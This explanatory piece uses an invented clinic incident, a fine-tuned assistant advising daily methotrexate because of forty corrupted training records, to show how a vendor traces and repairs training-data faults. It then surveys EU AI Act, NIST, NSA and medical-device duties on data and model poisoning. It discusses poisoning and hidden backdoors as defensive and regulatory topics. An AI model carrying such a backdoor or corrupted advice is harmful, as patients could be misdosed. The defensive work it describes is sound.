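In this invented example, a pharmacist notices that the clinic's AI assistant has told a patient to take methotrexate every day. The vendor doesn't yet know the cause, but it immediately blocks answers about the drug and saves the current model and its logs. A search of the logs finds the same advice in 31 conversations. The clinic calls those patients the same day.

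An engineer repeats the question with a clean prompt and no retrieved documents. The assistant still answers "daily", but the base model answers "weekly", which suggests that the fine-tuning data is the cause. The vendor restores the previous version, which it trained before the clinic changed its record system. That version answers "weekly" to all 100 test questions. By the evening the clinic has a usable assistant again, though the assistant lacks the newest records.

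The team then looks for the source. NIST calls methods that trace a failure after release back to the training records behind it "poison forensics". A search for the drug's name finds the forty bad records, and the change log shows that they all came through one export. The team compares the entire batch with the old system, because the same fault could have altered other weekly drugs. It also corrects any test records from that export and sets aside the notes the assistant has drafted since its release, because some may repeat the error and the vendor had planned to use them for the next version.

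An investigator shouldn't infer the cause from how suddenly the problem appeared. According to the NSA, gradual decline is more likely to come from changes in the incoming data, and an abrupt change from an attack. But in this case an honest error caused an abrupt change as soon as the vendor retrained the model, and a hidden backdoor might cause no visible change. If the log had shown that one employee made the forty edits by hand, the team would have needed to review everything else that person had changed.

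The team uses the original prescriptions to correct the forty records, because deleting the records would leave only twenty examples about the drug. A second person approves the corrections, the vendor signs a new version of the dataset, and the engineers retrain from the base model. A pharmacist writes 300 new questions about methotrexate, and the retrained model never answers "daily". Its error rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the vendor adds a fixed rule that blocks any answer recommending daily methotrexate for arthritis.

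The new model also answers 900 of 1,000 general questions correctly, as many as the restored version. For two weeks it runs silently on real cases while pharmacists compare its answers with those of the older model. Then it goes into use, and the vendor keeps both the old version and the faulty one for later investigation.

### Legal duties

NSA's guidance and NIST's classification are voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires some of the same precautions for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, even if that company built it on another company's base model.

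A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, emergency triage of patients, and legal research for judges. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as many medical devices. A coding assistant or a law firm's drafting tool would usually fall outside both groups. The Act also exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

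Article 10 requires providers to manage the design of their datasets, the collection and origin of the data, and its preparation, including labelling and cleaning. They must look for harmful biases and for gaps that could prevent compliance. The data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

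The Article doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify how to measure errors. An audit that counted errors across the whole collection could therefore miss a cluster like the clinic's. A sensible provider would also measure errors separately for the subjects where a mistake is most dangerous, but the Article doesn't require this.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or a model's pretrained components, which the Act calls data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act doesn't require signed datasets, partitioned training or a search for triggers, and it doesn't set a limit on the attack success rate. European standards can supply more detail, and providers that follow the official ones are presumed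 to comply.

The same Article requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This is relevant to models that learn from AI-written records, but it is less clear how the requirement applies to a vendor that trains each new version separately on notes the previous version helped to write.

Article 15 also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Buyers should ask for accuracy by subject as well as overall.

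Medical device rules already apply to many clinical products. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires developers to follow the state of the art in software development, risk management, information security and testing, but it doesn't set out specific tests for poisoned training data. In the United States, makers of devices that can connect to the internet must give the regulator, the FDA, a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. The law doesn't require that list to include training datasets. Abtahi and colleagues found that regulators rarely require tests of how well medical AI resists attacks.

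Medical device makers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days in the EU and 30 days in the United States. A retrained model may need a new regulatory review before hospitals can use it. US law lets a maker get certain future changes approved in advance through a change control plan. A maker that includes retraining on corrected data in that plan could restore a damaged product much sooner.
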